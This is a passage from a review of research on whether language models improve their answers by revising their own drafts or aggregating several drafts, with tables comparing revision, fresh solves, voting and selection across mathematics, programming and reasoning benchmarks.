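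Tao and colleagues also compared revision with a fresh solve by running each model ten times with its first answer in view and ten times without it. On mathematics, four models did equally well either way, and Claude did two points worse when it revised. On film ratings, all five models made errors 8% to 29% larger when they revised. On questions about the order of events, Claude did slightly better with its first answer in view (54.8% against 53.0%), a difference of four or five questions out of 250. That difference is statistically significant in their table, although their text says that no model gained significantly.

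A model that always kept its first answer would be as accurate as one that solved the mathematics problems afresh, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that the models solved them again. Tao and colleagues therefore compared the explanations, using numerical representations of their meaning. In all five models, the revised explanation was closer than the first one to the average of the model's fresh explanations. People's explanations moved slightly the other way. This suggests that revision moves a model towards its most typical answer.

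The same pull could explain the losses on film ratings, if the scores a model gives by default cover a narrower range than the true ones. When models revised other participants' ratings, they mostly improved those from people, which started further from the truth, but worsened those from other models. This fits the explanation, because a pull towards the default helps only when the default is closer to the truth than the draft is. But Tao and colleagues did not measure the drift on film ratings directly, and they say that anchoring on the earlier text could also explain the loss.

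### Finding an error and fixing it

On the mathematics task, the models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that models can detect their errors, but a model with no such ability would produce similar ratios. The five models started with accuracies of 75.0% to 94.8% and gained close to nothing from revision, so they fixed about as many answers as they spoiled. At 75% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones three to one, so a model that fixes as many as it spoils must change wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones. At 94.8%, the ratio is at least 18. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, meaning the models changed right and wrong answers about equally often.

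Another test separates finding an error from fixing it. Tao and colleagues told each model whether its answer to the mathematics question was right, without revealing the correct option. A model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the other three options would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected once the model knew they were wrong |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
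| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.8% |

Only two models beat guessing. Mistral and Llama did half as well as guessing, so they must often have repeated the rejected answer or moved to another plausible wrong one, as we would expect if a model's drafts share errors. The signal still raised every model's accuracy above ordinary revision, by 1.1 to 7.4 points, partly because models kept 97% to 99.9% of the answers they were told were right. Even one bit of external information therefore helps, but for weaker models much of the benefit comes from keeping right answers.

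Nearly all of the change on the mathematics task came in the first round of revision, even with as many as five rounds. The same was true when a model revised after reading two of its own independent drafts, which is a small version of aggregation.

### How far the result generalises

The instructions in this experiment push models to change their answers. They attribute the earlier answer to "another annotator", even when the model wrote it. They also ask the model whether it agrees and add that it doesn't have to. Experiments with replayed answers show that such labels can change how firmly a model sticks to its answer. When Tao and colleagues repeated the film task with a neutral prompt that allowed changes only for a specific error, models revised far less and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

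Zhang found the same sensitivity on BoolQ. Eleven models revised identical first answers under five prompts. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Prompts that encouraged switching more strongly added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

Most of the models that Tao and colleagues tested are also old. An appendix adds two newer ones, each run five times on the mathematics task. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These small losses agree with the main result, but GPT-5-mini had little left to correct. The appendix also doesn't compare revised answers with fresh solves, and it doesn't test film ratings, so it can't show whether newer models still make ratings worse.

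### Can revision help without new information?

Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation for the models' failure: without external information, revising cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer. One part of this is a mathematical fact. Let Y be the correct answer and X the question together with everything the model has learned. The model produces its draft D from X and some random numbers, and the random numbers have nothing to do with Y. For an ideal reasoner who already knows X, reading D changes nothing:

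H(Y | X, D) = H(Y | X),

where H is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. A draft is like a note to oneself, which cannot report anything that its writer did not know.

Unlike an ideal reasoner, however, a language model has not already drawn every conclusion that follows from X. Consider whether 8,051 is prime. The question determines the answer, so H(Y | X) is zero, but finding the answer takes work. On a first pass, a model might try every prime up to 41, find no divisor and wrongly conclude that the number is prime. On a second pass, given this work, it can continue from 43 and find that 8,051 = 83 × 97. It needs no outside information to do this, and the draft saves it from starting over.

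Tao and colleagues also measure a different quantity from the one in the theorem. They track the probability that the model gives the correct answer, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as a gain of log₂(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.26 bits. They acknowledge that this restates accuracy on another scale, and extra computation can raise accuracy. Their human participants also improved without receiving new information.

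The experiment also left most models little room for extra work. In both passes, the required format put the answer first and a comment of one or two sentences after it, so a model without built-in reasoning had to answer before writing any working. One would expect a gain near zero from such a second pass, whether or not information is the limit.

If unfinished work is what matters, revision should help most where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Stav and colleagues tested this with five models on several kinds of task, including logic puzzles of the kind that Kawada and Kellis used. A second pass raised accuracy on these puzzles for every model:

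| Model | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

When Stav and colleagues asked models to review their own answers, the models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles. Kawada and Kellis, by contrast, asked models to solve the same kind of puzzle after showing them a faulty solution, and the models almost always returned that solution. Being asked to review an answer may have prompted a check that the models in Kawada and Kellis's experiments skipped.

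Results were much more mixed on tasks where answers are hard to check. On a multiple-choice subset of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong first answer on 11.0% of the questions and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 8.5%. It was right both times on only 2.5%. Its accuracy was 11.0% before revision and 13.5% after. Two unrelated answers with those accuracies would both be right about 1.5% of the time, so the model was close to answering again from scratch. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

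Stav and colleagues also had language models rate the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark for how easily a solver could check an answer. Across subtasks, this rating correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. The models improved without new information, but they may have done so by solving the puzzles again more carefully instead of checking their first answers, since the experiment did not include a fresh solve with equal room for reasoning.

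Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K probably also reflects incomplete first answers. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4%, whereas the models that Tie and colleagues tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 86% on questions from the same dataset with a standard prompt. Such a low starting score suggests that the procedure cut the first answers short or discouraged the model from writing out its working.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, got a similar result by adding a single cue. They queried a small Qwen model a second time on 500 competition mathematics problems and added a sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Over 320,000 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 repairs and 23,500 losses. That imbalance rules out a plain fresh solve. But the second pass repaired 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled 23% of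 the right ones, so it gained only because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. On cryptic crosswords, repairs and losses nearly cancelled (5,380 and 5,004).

### What the draft itself contributes

A second pass can give a model another attempt, a changed prompt and a draft to read, all at once. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) separated these changes in *Revision or Re-Solving?*. In one condition, a model wrote a draft and a stronger model reviewed it. In others, the stronger model saw only the question or received the same review prompt with an empty draft. The empty draft was a stub of code that did nothing for programming problems, and a generic text ending in an arbitrary letter for multiple-choice questions.

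| Accuracy (%) | GPQA, pair 1 | GPQA, pair 2 | Programming, pair 1 | Programming, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 61.6 | 33.3 | 50.6 | 28.5 |
| Stronger model, question only | 76.3 | 89.9 | 61.1 | 43.1 |
| Stronger model, empty draft | 74.7 | 90.4 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Stronger model, real draft | 79.3 | 87.4 | 83.9 | 78.1 |

In pair 1, GPT-5-mini reviewed drafts by Gemini Flash Lite, and in pair 2, Gemini Flash reviewed drafts by GPT-4o-mini. Each step down the table isolates one of three effects, which Ning and colleagues call re-solving (a better model answers), scaffold (the review prompt and the form of a draft) and content (the draft's substance). For programming in pair 1, the total gain of 33.3 points is the sum of 10.5 from re-solving, 25.9 from scaffold and −3.1 from content.

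On GPQA, re-solving accounts for most of the gain. Replacing the empty draft with the real one raised accuracy by 4.5 points in one pair and lowered it by 3.0 in the other, and neither difference is statistically significant. With only 198 questions, the test could easily miss an effect of a few points. The arbitrary letter in the empty draft may also have misled the reviewer, which would make the real draft look more useful than it was.

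The programming results are more surprising. Showing the reviewer a stub with no solution in it raised accuracy by 26 and 43 points. Ning and colleagues suggest that giving the model code to complete turns the task into a repair job and leads it to produce a full, working program. A good part of the effect may come from badly formed answers to the plain prompt. Even on easy problems, GPT-5-mini passed the tests only 74.8% of the time when given the question alone, compared with 94.7% with the stub. Anyone comparing accuracy before and after review would have attributed this gain to error correction, although the stub contained no attempt to correct.

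The stronger model scored lower when it reviewed the weaker model's real drafts than when it reviewed the stub. In pair 1, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. The reviewer seems to have anchored on the flawed code. When the two models swapped roles, the content of the stronger model's drafts helped the weaker reviewer, by 14.6 and 26.8 points on GPQA and by 3.2 and 25.1 points on programming.

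These drafts all came from a different model, so the figures do not carry over directly to self-revision. When a model revises its own work, the first two rows of the table become the same condition and re-solving adds nothing on average, so any gain has to come from the prompt or the draft. A model's own drafts are neither weaker nor stronger than its fresh attempts, and the experiment does not show whether their content would help or hurt.

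### Reflection inside reasoning traces

Reasoning models are trained to write a long reasoning trace before they reply, usually through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model often reaches an answer early in the trace, then double-checks it or tries another method. Because the model can revise its answer within a single pass, researchers can compare the first answer in the trace with the last.

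*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the first and later answers of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, using 3,427 traces per model. Another language model marked every place where a trace stated a possible final answer. In more than 90% of cases, the next stated answer matched the previous one. In most models, less than 2% of cases changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of each model's output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

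These figures probably understate how much the models correct themselves. If a model catches an error before it states any answer, that correction counts as part of the first attempt. Many of the confirmations also concern answers that were already right, so there was nothing to correct. The reflection that comes after a stated answer still has some value. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first or third stated answer, depending on the problem, it used 24.5% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%.

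Training seems to improve the first answer much more than the ability to revise it. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after one to six stated answers, keeping the total amount of text constant. The models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. In two other models, reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but raised the gain from later reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1. Training on more examples of successful corrections did not make models better at correcting.

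d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked at changes of strategy within a trace, such as a model writing "wait" and trying another method. Across more than a million traces, mostly from small models that they had trained themselves, only 6.3% contained one. On mathematics, traces with a change of strategy were usually less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 20% of them, against 54% of the others. Part of the reason is that models hesitate more on hard problems. But when the researchers compared traces on the same problem for their smallest model, those with a change were still about 8 points less likely to be right. A change of strategy is therefore more often a sign of trouble than of insight, which does not mean that it causes the failure.

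Newer models gain more from reflection, at least on puzzles that invite reinterpretation. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. In traces that showed both a first and a final answer, every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones. The gains ranged from 0.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 11.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Qwen 3.8 Max gaining 8.4. The models corrected between 3% and 23% of their wrong first answers and changed at most 11% of their right ones to wrong ones. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's visible traces averaged only 105 characters per puzzle, so most of its reasoning was probably hidden.

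Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the traces in which it identified a conflict between its answer and the clues contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also reached better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao 2.1 Pro, for example, did not adopt 653 of the 1,084 better interpretations it reached.

Guo and colleagues tested whether earlier reasoning hindered models by restarting two Qwen models from the point where the models had detected a conflict. They restarted the models with either their earlier reasoning intact or only the puzzle and a short note of the evidence and the conflict. The table covers the cases where the answer at that point was wrong.

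| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | Kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | Kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Without the reasoning, both models abandoned wrong answers much more often, but usually for another wrong answer. They also made more errors in cases where the answer had been right. Anchoring therefore explains much of why the models kept wrong answers, but little of why they failed to solve the puzzles. In three separate attempts without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus produced at least one right answer in 16 of its 60 cases. When asked to choose among the three, it picked a right one in 10 of those 16.

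## Experiments that take the drafts away or alter them

Ning and colleagues found that an empty stub of code improved programming answers more than a real draft did. Researchers can check aggregation the same way. If a model answers correctly after reading four drafts, asking it the same question without them shows how much they contributed. Altering the drafts, for instance by hiding their answers or swapping in solutions to other problems, gives some idea of which parts the model used.

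### Why a right answer from wrong drafts proves little

When every draft is wrong, neither choosing nor voting can produce a correct answer, so a correct answer looks like recombination. *Learning to Refine* (2025) trained a model to improve on sets of four drafts and sorted the results by how many drafts were correct. When one draft was correct, the model was right 60.2% of the time, against 18.8% for a majority vote. When none were, it was right 5.9% of the time, which the paper presents as evidence of a general skill at refinement. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives an example of a correct answer that followed several wrong attempts and attributes it to synthesis across them.

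But the model may have reached some of these correct answers by solving the problem again from scratch, without relying on the drafts. A model that solves a problem on half its attempts will produce four wrong drafts in a row about 6% of the time, and its fifth attempt still has an even chance of being right. The 5.9% therefore needs to be compared with the rate at which the same model solves the same problems without seeing drafts. The drafts would have helped if that rate were 1%, but done harm if it were 15%.

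Farmanfarmaian measured that rate. Tao and colleagues had already compared revision with solving the problem from scratch, but aggregation studies had mostly compared their methods with voting and other ways of choosing.

### Five ways to use the same four drafts

The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, on 60 problems from the 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, two American mathematics contests for school students. The model wrote 24 solutions to each problem. Farmanfarmaian then drew sets of four, using the known answers to build sets with no correct draft, exactly one, or at least two. This gave 472 sets, of which 220 were all wrong. The study compared five ways of answering, three of which called the model again:

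- **Aggregation.** The model read the problem and the four drafts, each under a line stating its final answer. The prompt warned that some might be wrong and asked the model to reuse correct reasoning, fix mistakes and work out the solution itself.
- **Answers only.** The model read the problem and the four final answers, without the working.
- **Fresh solve.** The model read only the problem.

All three used the same sampling settings and output length limit. The other two ways were a vote among the four answers and a perfect chooser. The gap between aggregation and the fresh solve measures the whole effect of showing the drafts, including the effects of the longer prompt and different instructions.

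| Correct drafts out of four | Aggregation | Answers only | Fresh solve | Voting | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% | 100% |

The fresh solve's accuracy rises down the table because problems with more correct drafts tend to be easier, so the fair comparisons are within a row.

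When every draft was wrong, showing them to the model lowered its accuracy by 12 points. The model still reached the right answer 15.5% of the time. That would once have been taken as evidence of recombination, but the model would have been right more often without the drafts. With two or more correct drafts, aggregation beat the fresh solve by 29 points, and simply choosing a correct draft could explain that gain. Voting scored even higher without another model call, although its lead over aggregation could be due to chance (it did better on ten problems and worse on four).

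Reading the drafts can help most when exactly one of the four is correct. In a vote, that answer can at best tie, and only if the three wrong answers all differ. On these sets, aggregation was right about four times as often as voting, and its accuracy was 24 percentage points higher than that of a fresh solve.

### How firm the numbers are

Sets drawn from the same problem are not independent, so Farmanfarmaian counted the problems on which each method did better and adjusted for making three comparisons. The loss with no correct drafts and the gain with two or more passed this test, but the gain with one correct draft, though large, did not.

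The all-wrong result passed narrowly, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0236 against a threshold of 0.025. Only about 20 of the 55 problems in this group showed any difference between aggregation and the fresh solve. A split of 16 problems to 4 would give the reported p-value, and if one of those 16 had gone the other way, the result would have missed the threshold. The threshold was strict because Farmanfarmaian added the second contest after the first gave an inconclusive result, under a rule fixed in advance.

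The loss came from problems that the model could sometimes solve. Where at least one of its 24 solutions was correct, wrong drafts cut accuracy from 52.8% to 33.3% on AIME and from 36.5% to 7.7% on HMMT. On problems where all 24 had failed, aggregation and the fresh solve both scored zero on AIME, while on HMMT aggregation solved six sets out of 60 and the fresh solve solved four. If wrong drafts often held useful pieces that the model could not produce in one attempt, aggregation should have had a larger lead on these problems.

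The average loss in accuracy would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Farmanfarmaian constructed the all-wrong sets and weighted every problem equally. In ordinary sampling, a problem that the model solves half the time yields four wrong drafts in only one set out of 16, while a problem that it never solves yields them every time. Most naturally occurring all-wrong sets would therefore come from problems that the model rarely solves, where wrong drafts can't lower its accuracy much.

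### What the wrong drafts do

When aggregation over a set of all-wrong drafts gave a wrong answer, that answer matched one of the drafts' answers 85% of the time on AIME and 89% on HMMT. Wrong answers from fresh solves matched 37% and 51% of the time, which is the matching expected from shared error alone. The excess of 47 and 39 points suggests that the drafts influenced the answers. This excess alone does not explain the lost accuracy, because the model may copy wrong answers mainly on problems it would have gotten wrong anyway. Accuracy did not fall significantly more on problems with more matching.

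To test whether irrelevant drafts also lower accuracy, Farmanfarmaian replaced the drafts with similarly long solutions to other problems. Accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 17.3% with the real wrong drafts and 29.1% with no drafts in the same run. The difference between the two kinds of draft could be due to chance, but irrelevant drafts were clearly worse than none. Of the 192 wrong outputs, 104 matched an answer to a different problem. Much of the harm can therefore occur without a plausible error to mislead the model.

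One possible cause is that the model does less work of its own when it has drafts to read. On all-wrong sets, it wrote an average of 1,737 tokens when aggregating and 8,310 when solving afresh. Kawada and Kellis similarly saw models adopt wrong candidates after writing only a few words. The shorter output also reduced the median time per call to 14 seconds, compared with 56 for a fresh solve, excluding the time needed to write the drafts. But the experiment did not vary the length of the model's working independently, so it cannot show that shorter working caused the errors.

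Another test altered only the displayed answers. Farmanfarmaian moved the final answer of each wrong draft into a separate field, then showed it unchanged, hid it or replaced it with another wrong value. Replacing it made the model 6.8 points more likely to give the new value (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 11.8), so the displayed answer does affect some outputs. Hiding it changed accuracy by −0.5 points (−5.0 to 3.6), but in nearly every problem the hidden answers still appeared somewhere in the working, so this result does not show that they are harmless.

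The model can recombine drafts when the parts are easy to identify. In a constructed task, the correct answer was the sum of two numbers. One draft contained the first number, another contained the second, and both ended with a wrong answer. Aggregation succeeded 77% of the time, while the fresh solve and the answers-only prompt scored zero because they lacked the numbers. The experiment could therefore detect this simple kind of recombination. Contest solutions are harder to recombine because the model must also work out which steps are sound.

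### Does the model use the working or just the answers?

In the main results, the apparent benefit of showing the working depended on how responses were scored. With two or more correct drafts, aggregation beat the answers-only prompt by 18 points. However, the scoring program took the first answer in each response, and a model shown only answers sometimes stated an intermediate value before reaching the correct result.

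Farmanfarmaian generated all the responses again and scored them by both the first answer and the final answer. Including the working in the drafts added 16.1 points when the first answer was scored, but 0.8 when the final answer was. The main findings held when scoring switched to the final answer: the loss with all-wrong drafts grew from 11.8 to 15.9 points, and the gain with two or more correct drafts fell from 29.0 to 24.2. So when several drafts are right, their bare answers may help about as much as their full solutions, which is what we would expect if the model relies mostly on agreement among the drafts.

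Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*. They took sets of eight drafts, four to seven of them correct, and swapped the final answers so that most drafts ended on a wrong answer while their reasoning stayed the same. A model that followed the reasoning would lose little accuracy. Prompted aggregation had scored 80% to 90% on several benchmarks, but the swap cut its accuracy by as much as 52 points, often to below 30%. Its success on the original sets must have depended heavily on the stated answers.

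Farmanfarmaian also cut every draft off at its first answer, which removed any later correction. Almost all the original solutions had continued past that point, and about a fifth would have switched between right and wrong if graded by their last answer. Some of the "wrong" drafts may be solutions that the model went on to fix. The loss was still 9.9 points on the 178 all-wrong sets in which every draft's first and last answers were both wrong, but no one has tested whether complete drafts would cause the same loss.

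### How the mix of drafts decides which method wins

In practice, no one knows how many drafts are correct, and a method's overall accuracy depends on how often each case arises. Suppose that 30% of sets contain no correct draft, 20% contain one and 50% contain two or more. These frequencies are invented. With the accuracies that Farmanfarmaian measured, aggregation scores

0.3 × 15.5% + 0.2 × 67.2% + 0.5 × 88.7% ≈ 62%.

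The same sum gives 51% for voting and 47% for a fresh solve, so aggregation wins overall despite its losses on the all-wrong sets. Other mixes change the order:

| None correct | One correct | Two or more correct | Aggregation | Voting | Fresh solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 84% | **87%** | 57% |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | **62%** | 51% | 47% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | **43%** | 30% | 39% |
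| 80% | 5% | 15% | 29% | 15% | **33%** |

Voting does best when nearly every set has several correct drafts, and a fresh solve does best when most sets have none. If the other two cases keep the proportions of the first example, a fresh solve does better than aggregation once about 69% of sets are all wrong. This calculation holds each accuracy fixed, but a workload with more all-wrong sets would probably contain harder problems, which a fresh solve would also get right less often.

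Users can see whether any drafts agree. If all four answers differ, at most one is right, so voting gives little guidance. At the measured rates, aggregation beats a fresh solve if at least a third of such sets contain a correct draft. If two or more drafts agree, users can save compute by voting, but the drafts may agree because they share an error. This rule is an inference from the averages, and the experiment did not test it.

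### Larger models and models trained to reason

Farmanfarmaian also ran a version of the same model trained to reason at length. It solved so many problems that only three had sets in which every draft was wrong, too few to draw conclusions about the loss. With two or more correct drafts, it scored 96.0% with aggregation, 98.0% with voting and 84.0% with a fresh solve. The last figure is probably too low, because 37 of the 240 fresh attempts hit the length limit before giving an answer.

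*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on other models. It compared attempts from scratch with attempts made after reading one or two wrong drafts, testing eleven reasoning models on problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time. The prompt told the model to check each draft step by step and give a verdict before writing its own solution. The table shows selected results on 21 HMMT problems and 132 GPQA questions.

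| Model | HMMT: fresh solve | HMMT: one wrong draft | HMMT: two wrong drafts | GPQA: fresh solve | GPQA: one wrong draft | GPQA: two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% | 58.2% | 35.7% | 31.9% |
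| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% | 47.0% | 16.9% | 13.2% |

Neither training in reasoning nor an instruction to check the drafts removes the problem. The scores of the strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, fell much less, by no more than about six points on any of four sets of contest problems, although Gemini's near-perfect scores left little room to see an effect. The drafts came from three of the open-weight models, so GPT-5 and Gemini were never shown their own drafts, and the other models were shown theirs only some of the time.

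Cheng and colleagues also varied the mix of correct and wrong drafts, using up to four drafts. Correct drafts usually helped a good deal, but some models still struggled when most of the drafts were wrong. The result with one correct draft in four, which is promising but unresolved, is therefore harder to generalise.

Wrong drafts affect a model's method as well as its answer. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another and found that solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without seeing it. Errors can therefore carry over even when the model doesn't repeat the draft's answer.

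Telling the model that a draft was wrong should restore its accuracy if its only problem is failing to notice errors. The results varied by model. With that warning, Qwen3-32B scored 54.9% on the GPQA questions, close to its score when solving them from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5% on problems from the 2024 AIME, compared with 51.9% from scratch. GPQA is multiple-choice, so the warning also rules out one option, which may explain some of the recovery there.

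Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again from the question whenever it judged a draft wrong. Accuracy after one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts.

With more wrong drafts, the loss can be larger. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B eight wrong drafts and let it reason at length before answering. It solved 32.9% of the 2025 AIME problems, versus 71.7% when it saw only the question. It also did worse with the drafts on eight of nine other benchmarks, and scored zero with or without them on the ninth. About half the drafts came from a much weaker model, so this is a harsher test than showing the model its own drafts. Even the paper's trained method, which adjusts the model's weights to the drafts before it answers, scored about five points lower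 on average than the model did from the question alone.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HeavySkill*, reach a more favourable conclusion about large reasoning models. They gave each model 8 or 16 drafts, collected four aggregated answers, and measured how often at least one of the four was right. They report that in nearly half of their trials, this rate exceeded the share of problems with at least one correct draft, and they credit the model with combining insights across drafts. Their detailed results on four mathematics and science benchmarks show a higher rate only once, for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT (93.3% against 90.0%), though the rate was also higher for two of five models on a set of olympiad problems.

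Even these cases don't establish that the model recombined its drafts, because generating four aggregated answers also gave it four more chances to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues did not compare these answers with four fresh attempts. They also prompted the model to solve the problem from scratch if it judged every draft wrong.

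## Comparisons of aggregation methods, and counts of where their answers come from

Most benchmark studies of aggregation compare the accuracy of methods that pick a draft and methods that write a new answer. Since a newly written answer may still repeat one from a draft, some researchers have also counted how often the final answer appeared in none of the drafts.

### Can models tell their own drafts apart?

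*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and several Llama models. Each model answered a question several times, then read its own answers and gave the number of the one it judged best. The paper compared the accuracy of these choices with the accuracy of picking at random from the same answers. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, trivia, open-ended instructions and questions that test truthfulness.

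Choosing produced a statistically significant gain in only two cases, both on trivia. Llama-2-70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. Most other changes were small or negative. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3%, while Llama-2-70B-Chat fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. A random pick would produce no change on average, so most of these models did not choose measurably better than chance.

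This doesn't prove that the models were unable to choose. Jiang and colleagues sampled answers to which the model gave high probability. Such answers tend to be alike, so even a good choice among them gains little. They also scored an invalid reply as a choice of the worst draft. When they replaced the wrong answers with ones that were easier to reject, such as the correct answers to other trivia questions, the models chose better. So the models probably struggled mainly to tell right drafts from plausible wrong ones.

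Jiang and colleagues also report that reordering the drafts hardly changed the results. This is the only direct evidence on draft order in these comparisons, and it can't rule out that models always keep the first draft. Samples from one model are equally likely to be right in any position, so a model that always kept the first would be equally accurate in any order. It would also be about as accurate as a random pick, and most of the models were roughly that accurate. A better test would show the same drafts in several orders and count how often the model switched to a different draft.

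Newer models choose better, at least on mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* gave Qwen3 reasoning models eight of their own drafts and asked them to pick the best one by number.

| Model and test | One draft | Majority vote | Model's choice | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 63.3% | 48.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 53.3% |
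| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 33.5% | – | 34.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 76.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 40.4% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 55.8% | – | 58.3% | 67.0% |

The smaller model hardly improved on a single draft, while the larger one came close to a perfect chooser on the contest problems. But a model that reads eight answers can also pick the most common one, and such a vote alone beats a single draft on most of these tests. Qwen3-8B beat the vote by less than one problem out of 30 on AIME and less than two on HMMT. The 4B model, which the table leaves out, only matched the vote on those two contests. On programming tasks, where counting doesn't help because two correct programs rarely look the same, Qwen3-8B gained 2.5 points out of a possible 11. Much of the improvement since Jiang and colleagues' tests could therefore come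 from picking the most common answer.

### Picking a draft or writing a new answer

Li and colleagues compared picking with writing under a fixed budget of four model calls. The vote used four drafts. The other two methods used three drafts and a final call, in which the model either gave the number of the best draft or wrote an answer of its own. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Single answer | Majority vote | Picking a draft | Writing an answer |
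|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 76.5% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 41.1% | 40.4% | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 73.2% | – | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval, win rate) | 48.0% | – | 50.2% | 55.9% |

Writing beat picking on all four tasks, by the most on open-ended requests. Its lead over the vote was only one or two points.

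Li and colleagues also grouped the GPQA and programming results of another model, Llama 3 8B, by how many of the three drafts were correct. Writing a new answer gained most over picking a draft when only one draft was correct. It also solved some problems on which all three drafts were wrong. Li and colleagues took this as a sign of synthesis, but they did not compare it with new attempts made without the drafts. On GPQA, ruling out a few wrong options also makes a correct guess more likely.

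Their explanation is that ordinary training gives models far more practice in writing text than in judging it. As support, they report that the model assigned higher probabilities to the words of its output when it wrote an answer than when it made a choice. This result comes only from Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval. Copying would also produce it, since words already in the prompt are easy to predict.

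A model's confidence in a text also reveals little about whether the text is correct. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that returns whichever of eight drafts the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, Qwen3 4B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 77%, compared with 79% for a single draft.

### How often the final answer is new

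The most detailed count comes from Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*. They trained small models to read five drafts by Qwen2.5-7B and give a final answer, rewarding them when it was right. The prompt allowed the model to produce a new answer if no draft was correct. This table breaks down the answers of their largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, as percentages of all questions:

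| Test | Right, copied from a draft | Right, in no draft | Wrong, though a draft was right | Wrong, with no right draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| MATH | 75.6 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 5.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Olympiad problems | 34.9 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 52.2 |
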